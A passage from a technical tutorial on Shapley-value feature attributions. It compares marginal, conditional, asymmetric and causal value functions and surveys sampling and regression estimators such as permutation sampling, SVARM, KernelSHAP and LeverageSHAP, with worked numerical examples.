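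Path-dependent TreeSHAP, which approximates conditional values using the training counts stored in the trees, had an error of 1.181, almost the same as KernelSHAP's. This test has the opposite bias to Janzing and colleagues' test because it counts any difference between marginal and conditional values as an error. It is good evidence about which estimator to use once an analyst has chosen conditional values, but not about whether to choose them.

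The choice can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts and arranged the features into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most according to the combined method was the one that lowered it most according to KernelSHAP.

Frye and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict the model's output from an incomplete row. The training minimises squared error, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional expectation. On the drug survey, the network's error was 0.0441, close to the lowest achievable error of 0.0436, compared with 0.0634 for marginal filling. But each new model needs its own network. Their alternative method learns the distribution of the features and can be reused for any model trained on the same data, but its error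 was 0.0536 and it needed about ten times as many model evaluations.

### A copied column

Conditional attributions also depend on how many columns record the same information, a problem that better estimates do not solve. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formulas, and the fever-and-cough tree illustrates the effect. Suppose the hospital's data include a second cough column that exactly copies the first. The patient still has both symptoms and a predicted risk of 80, and there are still 60 points to divide.

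The copy contains no new information, so knowing either cough column is as good as knowing both. The three columns can now be added in six orders. Fever comes first in two of them and adds 20 points. In the other four, at least one cough column comes before fever, and fever adds 40. Fever's average is therefore (2 × 20 + 4 × 40)/6 = 33.3 points, and the cough columns share the remaining 26.7, or 13.3 each. Before the hospital added the copy, fever and cough each got 30 points. With nine identical cough columns, fever would get 38 points and the cough columns would get 22 in total.

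The marginal version avoids this if the tree never uses the copy. But suppose another tree predicts 80 only when the fever column and both cough columns say yes. It makes the same prediction for every real patient, yet its marginal values are different:

| Value function and tree | Fever | Cough | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, tree uses one cough column | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Marginal, tree requires both cough columns | 26.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
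| Conditional, either tree | 33.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. They point out that two fairness audits of the same model could report different Shapley values for a sensitive feature if only one audit included a perfectly correlated proxy as a separate feature.

Grouping related columns helps, but the result depends on when the analyst groups them. Aas and colleagues suggest clustering correlated features and adding up the SHAP values in each cluster, which would give cough 26.7 points. Treating the two cough columns as a single player before computing the Shapley values gives each symptom 30 points again. The analyst still has to decide which columns belong together, which is much harder when they are related but not identical.

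### Asymmetric Shapley values

When one feature is known to cause another, an analyst can use that knowledge to choose the orders. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, propose a weighted average:

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\Big[v\big(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

Asymmetric Shapley values usually give equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects, and zero weight to all other orders. They use the conditional value function and satisfy three of the four Shapley axioms, giving up only symmetry. They can also be used with partial causal knowledge. If the analyst knows only that age comes before education, the other features can still appear in any order.

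Suppose the numbers in the opening example come from a bike-rental model in which $x_1$ is temperature and $x_2$ is season, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The model uses only temperature. Season now affects temperature, so the only permitted order is season and then temperature. Season gets 0.8 because it makes warm weather likely, and temperature gets the remaining 0.2 for being higher than expected for the season.

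Frye and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts income from census data. They allowed only orderings in which age, sex, native country and race came before features they might influence, such as marital status and occupation. The average attribution for sex was fairly small when all orderings were included, but it was the largest of any feature under this restriction.

Reversing the order measures what a feature adds once the features it influences are known. In a made-up university admissions dataset, women were more likely to apply to the more competitive department, which the researchers treated as a legitimate reason for a difference in admission rates. They therefore put department before gender. Gender had no other route to admission in this dataset, and its attribution was zero. In a second dataset, men were also more likely to benefit from unrecorded referrals, and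 gender received a non-zero attribution. The method correctly distinguished the two cases, but the researchers first had to decide which route from gender to admission was fair.

Causal ordering does not fully solve the copied-column problem, although Kumar and colleagues write that the original attributions would stay the same. If the copy must come after the original cough column, it gets zero. But three orders remain, and fever comes first in only one of them. If those orders are weighted equally, fever gets 33.3 and cough gets 26.7. They would return to 30 each only if the copy also had to come after fever.

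The attributions can also change abruptly when an analyst adds a causal link, even if the link has no effect. Consider a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes", and 0 otherwise. If each feature is "yes" half the time, the average prediction is 1/2, and each feature gets 1/4 when the prediction is 1. If an analyst declares that the first feature causes the second, with a strength of zero, the first feature's attribution drops to 0 and the second's rises to 1/2. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues use this example in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) to argue for putting causal knowledge into the value function instead.

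### Causal Shapley values

Causal Shapley values, also called do-Shapley values, keep all orders equally likely but define a coalition's value as

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

Janzing and colleagues start from the same expression but apply it to the numbers that an analyst enters into a model. Heskes and colleagues apply it to features in the world. Setting the season to summer would therefore raise the temperature, but heating the air would not change the season. If the analyst has a complete causal diagram with no hidden common causes, the absent features follow the distribution

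$$P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S)) = \prod_{j \in \bar S} P\big(X_j \mid X_{pa(j)\cap \bar S},\, x_{pa(j)\cap S}\big)$$

where $pa(j)$ stands for the direct causes of feature $j$. In words, one draws each absent feature given its direct causes, using the fixed values for any causes in the coalition.

The results for the opening model, which uses only $x_1$, depend on why the two features are correlated. The table gives the values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ at (1, 1):

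| Reason for the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| A hidden common cause | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) |
| Each affects the other | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |

The marginal and conditional columns never change, since neither method uses causal information. The asymmetric method cannot distinguish a hidden common cause from mutual influence, because in both cases neither feature comes first. The causal method gives $x_2$ credit only if changing it would change $x_1$.

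Heskes and colleagues also divide each causal value into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect comes from entering the feature's own value into the model, and the indirect effect comes from the resulting change in the features that are still absent. In the season-and-temperature example, the 0.6 for temperature is entirely direct and the 0.4 for season is entirely indirect. Marginal values include only direct effects, so a cause that affects the prediction only through other features gets a marginal value of zero.

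They tested the methods on bike rentals in Washington, D.C. Their XGBoost model predicted similar numbers of rentals for 10 October and 3 December 2012 (6,117 and 6,241). The temperature was about 13°C on both days, which is cool for early October and warm for December. The marginal method explained both predictions almost identically, mainly by temperature. The asymmetric method gave most of the credit to season, and the causal method divided it between season and temperature. They prefer the causal explanation because it seems closer to how people assign causes, but they say that user studies still need to test this.

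### The causal knowledge these methods need

Asymmetric values require at least a partial order of causes and effects. *shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that computes conditional, asymmetric and causal values. For asymmetric and causal values, the user arranges the features into groups, with causes before effects. For causal values, the user must also state whether the features within each group are confounded, meaning that they share a hidden common cause. In the bike study, the order was the long-term trend, then season, then weather. The researchers assumed that the two season variables shared a hidden common cause and that the weather variables influenced one another.

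Even with a complete causal diagram, a hidden common cause can prevent an analyst from working out the effect of an intervention from the available data. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) prove that if the data and diagram determine the effect of setting each feature alone, they also determine the effect of setting any coalition of features. An analyst with 30 features can therefore check for this problem with 30 tests instead of over a billion.

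Witter and colleagues also found a way to compute causal Shapley values exactly without evaluating every coalition. In the bike example, once the temperature is fixed, fixing the season as well doesn't change the prediction, so temperature alone and temperature with season have the same value and need only one calculation. In a chain of ten features, where each affects only the next and the last affects the outcome, a coalition's value depends only on whichever of its features is nearest the outcome. Ten single-feature interventions, plus the average outcome for the empty coalition, are then enough to value all 1,024 coalitions. But if every feature affects the outcome directly, every coalition needs its own calculation.

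The researchers tested their method on 156 tabular datasets, and the number of distinct calculations was often well below the maximum. However, they used an algorithm to learn the causal diagrams from the data and then treated them as correct. The values are exact for a given diagram, so any mistake in the diagram carries over into the attributions.

Speed and data requirements also limit the use of these methods. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value for financial and other risk decisions in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They left out causal values and on-manifold values that need a generative model, because these are often too slow for production systems or rely on assumptions those systems cannot meet.

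### A simulation with 50 features

Cickovic and Serafino tested common explanation methods on artificial data in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog. The post gives their views, not the Bank's. They created two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, though the typical correlation between two features was only about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise.

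They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network on each dataset, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two methods that measure a feature's effect across the whole dataset. They repeated the experiment 500 times and compared the top ten features with the true ranking, using a measure that equals 1 when two rankings agree perfectly. Agreement was close to 1 with independent features. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the model and method. Agreement was negative in some runs, and in many runs one of the three most important features dropped out of the top ten.

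The true ranking came from the coefficients used to generate the data, so the test mixed the model's errors with those of the explanation method. If a random forest relies on a correlated stand-in instead of the feature that drives the outcome, an accurate explanation of the forest should rank the stand-in highly, but this test would count that as the explanation method's mistake. For the linear regression, comparing the explanations with the learned coefficients would separate the two kinds of error. The results are therefore a stronger warning against using SHAP to find what drives an outcome than against using it to describe a model.

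Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping related features, such as those describing a borrower's credit behaviour, and reporting one attribution per group. They regard conditional and causal SHAP as impractical for most routine work, because conditional SHAP requires the joint distribution of the features and causal SHAP requires a reliable causal diagram. They also suggest changing a model's inputs in structured "what if" tests to see how its output changes.

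## Estimating Shapley values by sampling feature orderings

Computing exact Shapley values requires the value of every coalition of features, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. Under the marginal value function, each coalition's value is an average over background rows. With 30 features and 100 background rows, explaining one prediction takes about 107 billion model evaluations, or about 30 hours at a million per second.

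The usual remedy is to average over a random sample of feature orderings instead of all of them. Mann and Shapley did this in 1960 to study voting power in the US Electoral College (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021, *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*). *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (Castro, Gómez and Tejada, 2009) developed the method for games in general, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko used it to explain predictions.

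### One ordering at a time

Castro and colleagues' algorithm estimates all the Shapley values together. Applied to a model, it works as follows:

1. Put the $M$ features in a random order, with all orders equally likely.
2. Compute the value of the empty coalition, with every feature filled from the background data.
3. Switch the features to their known values one by one, in the chosen order, and compute the new value after each switch.
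4. Credit each change in value to the feature just switched.
5. Repeat with new random orderings, and average each feature's credits.

Consecutive steps share a coalition value, so an ordering of $M$ features needs only $M + 1$ values. With $B$ background rows, each ordering takes $B(M + 1)$ model evaluations. A thousand orderings of 30 features with 100 background rows take 3.1 million evaluations, or about three seconds at the speed assumed above.

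Štrumbelj and Kononenko sample for each feature separately, drawing a new ordering and new replacement values each time. They compute the value just before and just after the feature joins, so each contribution takes two evaluations, and the estimates no longer add up exactly to the right total. But an analyst can draw more samples for features whose contributions vary a lot. Chen and colleagues think this explains why the approach did well on a dataset with 280 features, many of which probably had little effect.

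A game with three features is small enough to list every ordering. Suppose the coalition values, in points of risk above the average, are:

| Known features | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 62 |

The six orderings then give these contributions:

| Ordering | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
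| 1-2-3 | 10 | 40 | 12 |
| 1-3-2 | 10 | 52 | 0 |
| 2-1-3 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| 2-3-1 | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| 3-1-2 | 10 | 52 | 0 |
| 3-2-1 | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 24 | 34 | 4 |

The Shapley values are (24, 34, 4). Every row adds up to 62, so an estimate from any number of complete orderings does too, even if the individual values are inaccurate. For example, an analyst who sampled only the ordering 1-2-3 would report 10 for feature 1, less than half its Shapley value.

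### How many orderings to sample

A feature's Shapley value is its expected contribution in a random ordering, so the average over $K$ random orderings is an unbiased estimate of it. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$'s contribution across orderings, and the draws are independent, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{K}$$

Feature 1's contributions have a variance of 212, so 100 orderings give a standard error of $\sqrt{2.12}$, or about 1.5 points. Halving the error takes four times as many orderings.

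Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, turn a desired accuracy into a number of orderings. Suppose the error should reach $\varepsilon$ with probability no greater than $\delta$. If the variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality limits that probability to $\sigma_i^2/(K\varepsilon^2)$, and setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

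$$K \ge \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

If one knows only the range $r_i$, the gap between the feature's largest and smallest contributions, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability to $2e^{-2K\varepsilon^2/r_i^2}$. This gives

$$K \ge \frac{r_i^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating feature 1 to within 2 points with 95% probability requires 1,060 orderings by the first formula and 473 by the second, which uses a range of $42 - 10 = 32$. Sampling is unnecessary for a game with only six orderings, but neither formula includes the number of features, so a 30-feature game with the same variance and range would need no more samples. The guarantee covers one feature at a time. To cover all 30 at once, one can divide $\delta$ by 30, which raises the second formula's figure to 908.

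Users rarely know the variance, and the range they can guarantee is often too wide to help. If a model predicts a probability, each contribution lies between −1 and 1, so the range is at most 2. An error below 0.01 would then require almost 74,000 orderings. A common alternative is to estimate the variance from the sampled contributions and assume that their average is normally distributed, which would require only about 204 orderings for feature 1. Maleki and colleagues object that this assumption becomes exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity, and that its error is unknown for any finite number. However, Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) found in *Shapley Values* that it closely predicted the actual spread of the estimates in games with four and ten features.

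### Running an ordering backwards

One way to reduce the variance with little extra computation is to follow each ordering with its reverse. In the three-feature game, 1-2-3 gives (10, 40, 12) and 3-2-1 gives (42, 20, 0), which average to (26, 30, 6). This is much closer to (24, 34, 4) than either ordering alone.

The remaining error comes entirely from the three-way interaction. Features 1 and 2 contribute 10 and 20 separately and another 20 together, and knowing all three features adds another 12. In any ordering, the last feature added from an interacting group gets the whole interaction. Averaging an ordering with its reverse therefore splits a two-way interaction equally, as the Shapley value requires. In a three-way interaction, however, the middle feature is never last, so the 12 points are split (6, 0, 6) instead of (4, 4, 4). Without this interaction, the full coalition has a value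 of 50, and the two orderings give (10, 40, 0) and (30, 20, 0). Their average, (20, 30, 0), is exact.

The permutation explainer in the `shap` library uses these forward-and-reverse pairs. According to its manual, a single pair gives exact values if no interaction involves more than two features. Mayer and Wüthrich could find no published proof of this, so they supplied one. A pair takes about $2M$ coalition values. Further random pairs improve the estimates for models with larger interactions, which can need many pairs. In one of Mayer and Wüthrich's examples, two features interacted only with each other, and three others interacted in a more complicated way. One pair of orderings gave exact values for the first two features, but gave 1.48 instead of 0.60 for one of the other three. If two pairs of orderings give different values, the model must have interactions among three or more features.

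Pairing often helps with larger interactions too. Let $P$ be the features that come before $i$ in an ordering. In the reverse ordering, the features before $i$ are all those outside $P \cup \{i\}$, and the average of the two contributions is

$$h(P \cup \{i\}) - h(P), \qquad h(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(S) - v(N \setminus S)\big]$$

Anything a coalition and its complement have in common cancels out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove that the Shapley value depends only on $h$, so this cancellation removes only noise. For feature 1, the three possible pairs give 26, 26 and 20, with a variance of 8. The average of two independent orderings, which takes the same amount of computation, would have a variance of 106.

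Reversing an ordering does not always help. Suppose the expected risk rises by 60 points as soon as any two of three symptoms are known. The middle symptom in the ordering then gets all 60 points, and it stays in the middle when the ordering is reversed, so the second run doubles the computation without adding information. Mitchell and colleagues also developed ways to choose orderings that are spread evenly over all the possibilities, but Chen and colleagues, reviewing that work, conclude that reversal performs nearly as well as these more complex methods.

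### Sampling by coalition size

A feature's contribution often depends on how many others are already known. Feature 1 contributes 10 if it joins first, 10 or 30 (averaging 20) if it joins second, and 42 if it joins last. Stratified sampling estimates the average contribution separately for each coalition size, then averages these estimates with equal weight. For feature 1, this is $(10 + 20 + 42)/3 = 24$.

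About 179 of feature 1's variance of 212 comes from differences between the three sizes, and only 33 from differences within them. Drawing equally from each size removes the 179. Drawing more often from the sizes where contributions vary most reduces the variance further. Here, contributions vary only within the middle size, so one draw from each of the others is enough. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) includes a proof that, with the best allocation of draws, the variance is never higher than with ordinary sampling of orderings. Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues, in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, report an average gain of around 30%.

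However, these comparisons are based on the number of contributions sampled, and stratified contributions require more computation. Each one takes two coalition values because there is no complete ordering to walk through. With 30 features, there are also 900 combinations of feature and coalition size to sample, and the best allocation of samples depends on variances that the analyst has to estimate first.

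### Using each value for every feature

Walking through an ordering uses each coalition's value for at most two features, the one that has just joined and the one about to join. But the value of 50 for features 1 and 2 is informative about all three, since it is a value with feature 1, with feature 2 and without feature 3. To use it for all of them, one can split the Shapley value into two averages, where $w(S)$ is the usual Shapley weight:

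$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w(S)\, v(S \cup \{i\}) \;-\; \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w(S)\, v(S)$$

For feature 1, the average value with the feature is 34 and the average without it is 10, a difference of 24.

Wang and Jia introduced this kind of reuse in 2023 for the Banzhaf value and called it maximum sample reuse (MSR). Plain averages are enough for the Banzhaf value because it weights all coalitions equally. For the Shapley value, the average must correct for how often each coalition is drawn. If $q(S)$ is the probability of drawing $S$, each sampled value counts towards feature $i$ with weight $w(S \setminus \{i\})/q(S)$ if $S$ includes the feature, and $-w(S)/q(S)$ if it does not. The average of these weighted values is unbiased. According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, it is the same estimator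 as an unbiased version of KernelSHAP, a regression-based method.

Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, avoid the correction with an algorithm called SVARM. It alternates between two sampling distributions. A coalition from one updates the "with" average of every feature it includes, and a coalition from the other updates the "without" average of every feature it leaves out. They chose the distributions so that plain averages are unbiased. After $T$ coalition values, the variance of each estimate is at most

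$$\frac{2H_M}{T - 2M}\big(\sigma_{i+}^2 + \sigma_{i-}^2\big), \qquad H_M = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{M}$$

where $\sigma_{i+}^2$ and $\sigma_{i-}^2$ are the variances of coalition values with and without the feature. $H_M$ grows only logarithmically, to about 4 for 30 features, whereas the variance from sampling orderings is roughly $M\sigma_i^2/T$.

The two formulas contain different variances, though. An ordering compares a coalition with the same coalition plus one feature, so whatever the two have in common cancels, whereas SVARM compares unrelated coalitions. In the three-feature game, the variances of coalition values with and without feature 1 are 592 and 100, compared with 212 for its marginal contributions. With 30 features and a large budget, SVARM's bound is lower only if its two variances sum to less than about 3.8 times $\sigma_i^2$, which is hard to achieve when each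 feature changes the prediction only a little.

Stratified SVARM reduces this problem by keeping separate averages for each coalition size. Each sampled coalition updates one average for every feature. In Kolpaczki and colleagues' tests on three models with 14 features, a version that never drew the same coalition twice was clearly more accurate than ordinary sampling of orderings and about as accurate as KernelSHAP. Plain SVARM had more mixed results in Fumagalli and colleagues' tests. On a 30-feature cancer dataset, with about 2,300 coalition values, the mean squared error was 0.022 for MSR, 0.0035 for SVARM and 0.00011 for sampling orderings. Sampling orderings was also the most accurate of the three on the other five tree ensembles they tested, while SVARM was the most accurate on a language model and an image model.

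### Error from the background rows

Sampling more orderings cannot correct for an unrepresentative background sample. A feature's marginal Shapley value is the average of its baseline Shapley values, one for each background row. Chen and colleagues note that the estimate is unbiased if the rows are independent random draws. Even with every ordering included, its variance is $s_i^2/B$, where $B$ is the number of background rows and $s_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$'s baseline Shapley value across rows.

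This can be the larger source of error. In the fever-and-cough tree, fever's values against the four reference patients (40, 0, 80 and 0) have a variance of 1,100. With 100 random background patients, the standard error is 3.3 points, even though there are only two orderings and both are easy to compute. Reducing it to 1 point would take 1,100 patients. Chen and colleagues mention using k-means clustering, which groups similar rows, to choose small background samples that cover the data better. But rows chosen this way are not random draws, so the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

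A user can measure the two errors separately. To find the error from sampling orderings, the user keeps the background rows fixed and reruns the explanation several times with new random orderings. The standard deviation of a feature's Shapley value across the runs estimates the standard error of a single run. If the software stores the feature's contribution from each ordering, one run is enough, and the standard error is the standard deviation of those contributions divided by $\sqrt{K}$. When each ordering is paired with its reverse, each pair counts as one observation because its two contributions are not independent.

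Repeating the explanation with several independent background samples of the same size shows how much error comes from the background, provided each run uses enough orderings to make the error from sampling them negligible. Otherwise, the spread of the results includes both errors. Drawing a new background row for each ordering, much as Štrumbelj and Kononenko do, lets one standard error cover both sources. It also makes better use of a fixed number of model evaluations than running every ordering on every row.

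## KernelSHAP and later regression estimators

Regression is another way to use each coalition's value in the estimate for every feature. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the original SHAP paper, evaluates a random sample of coalitions and fits an additive function to their values. The fitted coefficients are its estimates of the Shapley values. The most accurate general-purpose estimators published since also fit a function to sampled coalition values. They differ in the kind of function and in how they choose the coalitions.

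### Shapley values as a least-squares fit

Consider an additive function of the features in a coalition, $g(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$, and choose its coefficients to minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<M} k(S)\,\big[v(S) - g(S)\big]^2, \qquad k(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

subject to $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$ and $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The solution is exactly the set of Shapley values. The weight $k(S)$ is the Shapley kernel, which gives KernelSHAP its name. For the empty and full coalitions its denominator is zero, so their weights are infinite and $g$ has to match both values perfectly. The two constraints have the same effect, and the second of them is the efficiency axiom.

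Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau proved this theorem in 1988. Lundberg and Lee reached it from LIME, which chooses the weights for its linear fit heuristically. They worked out which weights would make the fit return Shapley values, and came across the equivalent result from econometrics while preparing their paper. The kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With 30 features, a coalition of 1 or 29 features has about 40 million times the weight of a coalition of 15.

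In the three-feature game from the previous section, all six weights are 1/3, so they have no effect on the solution. The full coalition is worth 62, so $g(\{2,3\})$ must equal $62 - \phi_1$. The value of 20 for features 2 and 3 is therefore also evidence about feature 1, and it points to $62 - 20 = 42$. Each feature gets two such figures:

| Feature | From the feature alone | From the other two features | Average |
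|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 62 − 20 = 42 | 26 |
| 2 | 20 | 62 − 10 = 52 | 36 |
| 3 | 0 | 62 − 50 = 12 | 6 |

Without the constraint, the averages would minimise the squared error, but they add up to 68. Subtracting 2 from each brings the total down to 62 with the smallest increase in squared error, and gives the Shapley values, (24, 34, 4). The fit is poor, predicting 24 for feature 1 alone when the true value is 10, but no other additive function that meets the constraints has a smaller squared error.

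The same steps work for any number of features. Because the kernel depends only on coalition size, every feature enters the regression in the same way, and the solution simplifies to

$$\phi_i = \frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{M} + \sum_{0<|S|<M} \frac{M\,\mathbf{1}[i \in S] - |S|}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}\; v(S)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i \in S]$ is 1 if the coalition includes feature $i$ and 0 otherwise. If it does, the numerator is $M - |S|$, which cancels the same factor below and leaves the Shapley weight for $i$ joining the rest of $S$. If it does not, the numerator is $-|S|$, which cancels the other factor and leaves minus the Shapley weight for $i$ joining $S$. The first term supplies the missing contributions of the full and empty coalitions. The whole expression is then the average value with the feature minus the average value without it, which is the Shapley value. Musco and Witter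 (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, give a short proof along these lines.

### KernelSHAP in practice

The full regression needs all $2^M$ coalition values. KernelSHAP solves it on a sample:

1. Compute the values of the empty and full coalitions.
2. Draw $T$ coalitions with probability proportional to the kernel. This means drawing a size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(M-s))$, then a random coalition of that size.
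3. For each coalition, fill the absent features from the background rows, run the model on every completed row and average the predictions.
4. Fit the additive function to the $T$ values by least squares, subject to the two constraints.

The fit in step 4 gives every draw equal weight because the sampling probabilities already account for the kernel. With 100 background rows, 2,000 coalitions require 200,000 model evaluations. The regression does not depend on how step 3 fills in the absent features, so Chen and colleagues treat the value function and the estimator as separate choices. The same loss can train a neural network that outputs attributions directly.

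As with sampled orderings, a correct total doesn't show that the individual values are accurate. If KernelSHAP drew only the coalitions {1} and {2} in the three-feature game, it would return 10 and 20 for those features and assign the remaining 32 to feature 3, whose Shapley value is 4. If it drew {1} and {1, 2}, it would return (10, 40, 12), the same values as the single ordering 1-2-3 gives.

If there are enough samples to cover every coalition of a given size, the `shap` library includes them all instead of drawing at random. It also has an optional penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero, which makes explanations shorter, but the regression then no longer solves the Shapley problem exactly. Many implementations approximate the infinite weights with very large numbers, but building the constraints into the regression is safer. Fumagalli and colleagues avoid the large weights as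 numerically unstable.

### Bias, variance and when to stop

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, studied how these estimates behave. Write each sampled coalition as a vector $z$ of ones and zeros. KernelSHAP's answer depends on two sample averages:

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t z_t^\top, \qquad \hat b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t\big(v(z_t) - v(\varnothing)\big)$$

The matrix $\hat A$ records how often each pair of features appears together. The solution multiplies $\hat A^{-1}$ by $\hat b$, and the expected value of that product is hard to work out. Covert and Lee could therefore prove that KernelSHAP converges to the Shapley values as the sample grows, but not that it is unbiased for a finite sample.

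They also built a version that is unbiased. The sampling probabilities are known, so one can calculate the true average of $zz^\top$ and use it in place of $\hat A$. On a census-income prediction, over 250 runs, both versions' errors came almost entirely from variance, and the unbiased version had far more of it. Covert and Lee then compared how many samples each version needed to reach the same accuracy on four datasets, with and without a technique called paired sampling. The table gives multiples of the best result for each dataset:

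| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| KernelSHAP | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An additive game shows why the unbiased version does so badly. Any sufficiently varied set of coalitions lets KernelSHAP fit such a game perfectly and return its exact Shapley values. The unbiased version still gives a different answer for each sample, because $\hat b$ changes with the coalitions drawn and the fixed matrix does nothing to offset this. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* puts the difference into a formula that covers most estimators of this kind. With $T$ independently drawn coalitions, the mean squared error for feature $i$ is approximately

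$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[c_i(S)\,\big(v(S) - h(S)\big)\big]$$

where $c_i(S)$ is the weight of the sampled value in the estimate for feature $i$ and $h$ is an approximation to the game. The unbiased version has $h = 0$, so its error depends on the size of the coalition values. For KernelSHAP, $h$ is the best additive fit, so only the part of the game that the fit misses adds to the error. Later estimators reduce the error further with a better $h$, better sampling probabilities, or both.

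The original KernelSHAP did not indicate how many coalitions to sample. Covert and Lee found that its variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of coalitions sampled, and used this to estimate the error during a run. Their method splits the samples into small batches, computes a separate set of estimates from each, and scales the variance between batches down to the full sample size. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest Shapley values. Suppose that after 1,000 coalitions the largest standard error is 2 points and the gap is 30 points. The 1% target is 0.3 points, so the run needs $(2/0.3)^2 \approx 44$ times as many coalitions, or about 44,000 in total. In their tests, such forecasts tended to be too high early in a run and became more accurate as it went on. The method estimates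 only the error from sampling coalitions, not the error from the background rows.

### Pairing a coalition with its complement

Paired sampling draws each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Covert and Lee found that this reduced the number of samples KernelSHAP needed by a factor of nine on average. Paired sampling is the regression counterpart of running an ordering backwards. In the three-feature game, the regression on the pairs {1} with {2, 3} and {3} with {1, 2} gives (26, 30, 6), the same result as averaging the ordering 1-2-3 with its reverse.

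For several years, researchers could explain the improvement only in special cases. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a general explanation by splitting the game into two parts. The odd part is half the difference between a coalition's value and its complement's, so it changes sign when the two are swapped. The even part is half the sum of the two values, so it stays the same. As the previous section showed, pairing an ordering with its reverse cancels whatever a coalition and its complement have in common, so the even part has Shapley values of zero. Earlier papers had found this in a different form, but Fumagalli and colleagues connected it to the regression.

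With paired samples, the regression's squared error separates into an error for the odd part and an error for the even part, because the cross terms at a coalition and its complement have opposite signs and cancel. For an additive function $g$, the sum $g(S) + g(N \setminus S)$ equals $v(\varnothing) + v(N)$ whatever the coefficients are, so the even part of $g$ is fixed and the coefficients fit only the odd part of the game. Without pairing, the even part of the game adds noise to the estimates.

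Pairing does not help in every game, although Covert and Lee write that it lowers the variance of every Shapley estimate. Their proof covers an intermediate average, $\hat b$, and does not extend to the estimates. A counterexample for KernelSHAP is the game in which any two of three symptoms raise the risk by 60 points. The value of {1} implies that feature 1 contributes 0, and the value of {2, 3} implies $60 - 60 = 0$, so the second evaluation adds no information. Such cases seem to be rare in practice. Musco and Witter found that pairing reduced the error of their estimator by a factor of about four or more at every sample size they tried.

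### LeverageSHAP

Drawing coalitions in proportion to the kernel is a reasonable choice, but nothing in the least-squares theorem requires it. LeverageSHAP, from Musco and Witter, uses leverage scores instead. In a regression, the leverage score of a data point measures how much the fitted value there depends on that point's own observed value. Sampling in proportion to these scores is a standard way to solve a large regression from few observations. Calculating them normally requires the whole table of data, which here would have a row for almost every coalition. Musco and Witter proved that the score of a coalition is simply

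$$\ell_S = \binom{M}{|S|}^{-1}$$

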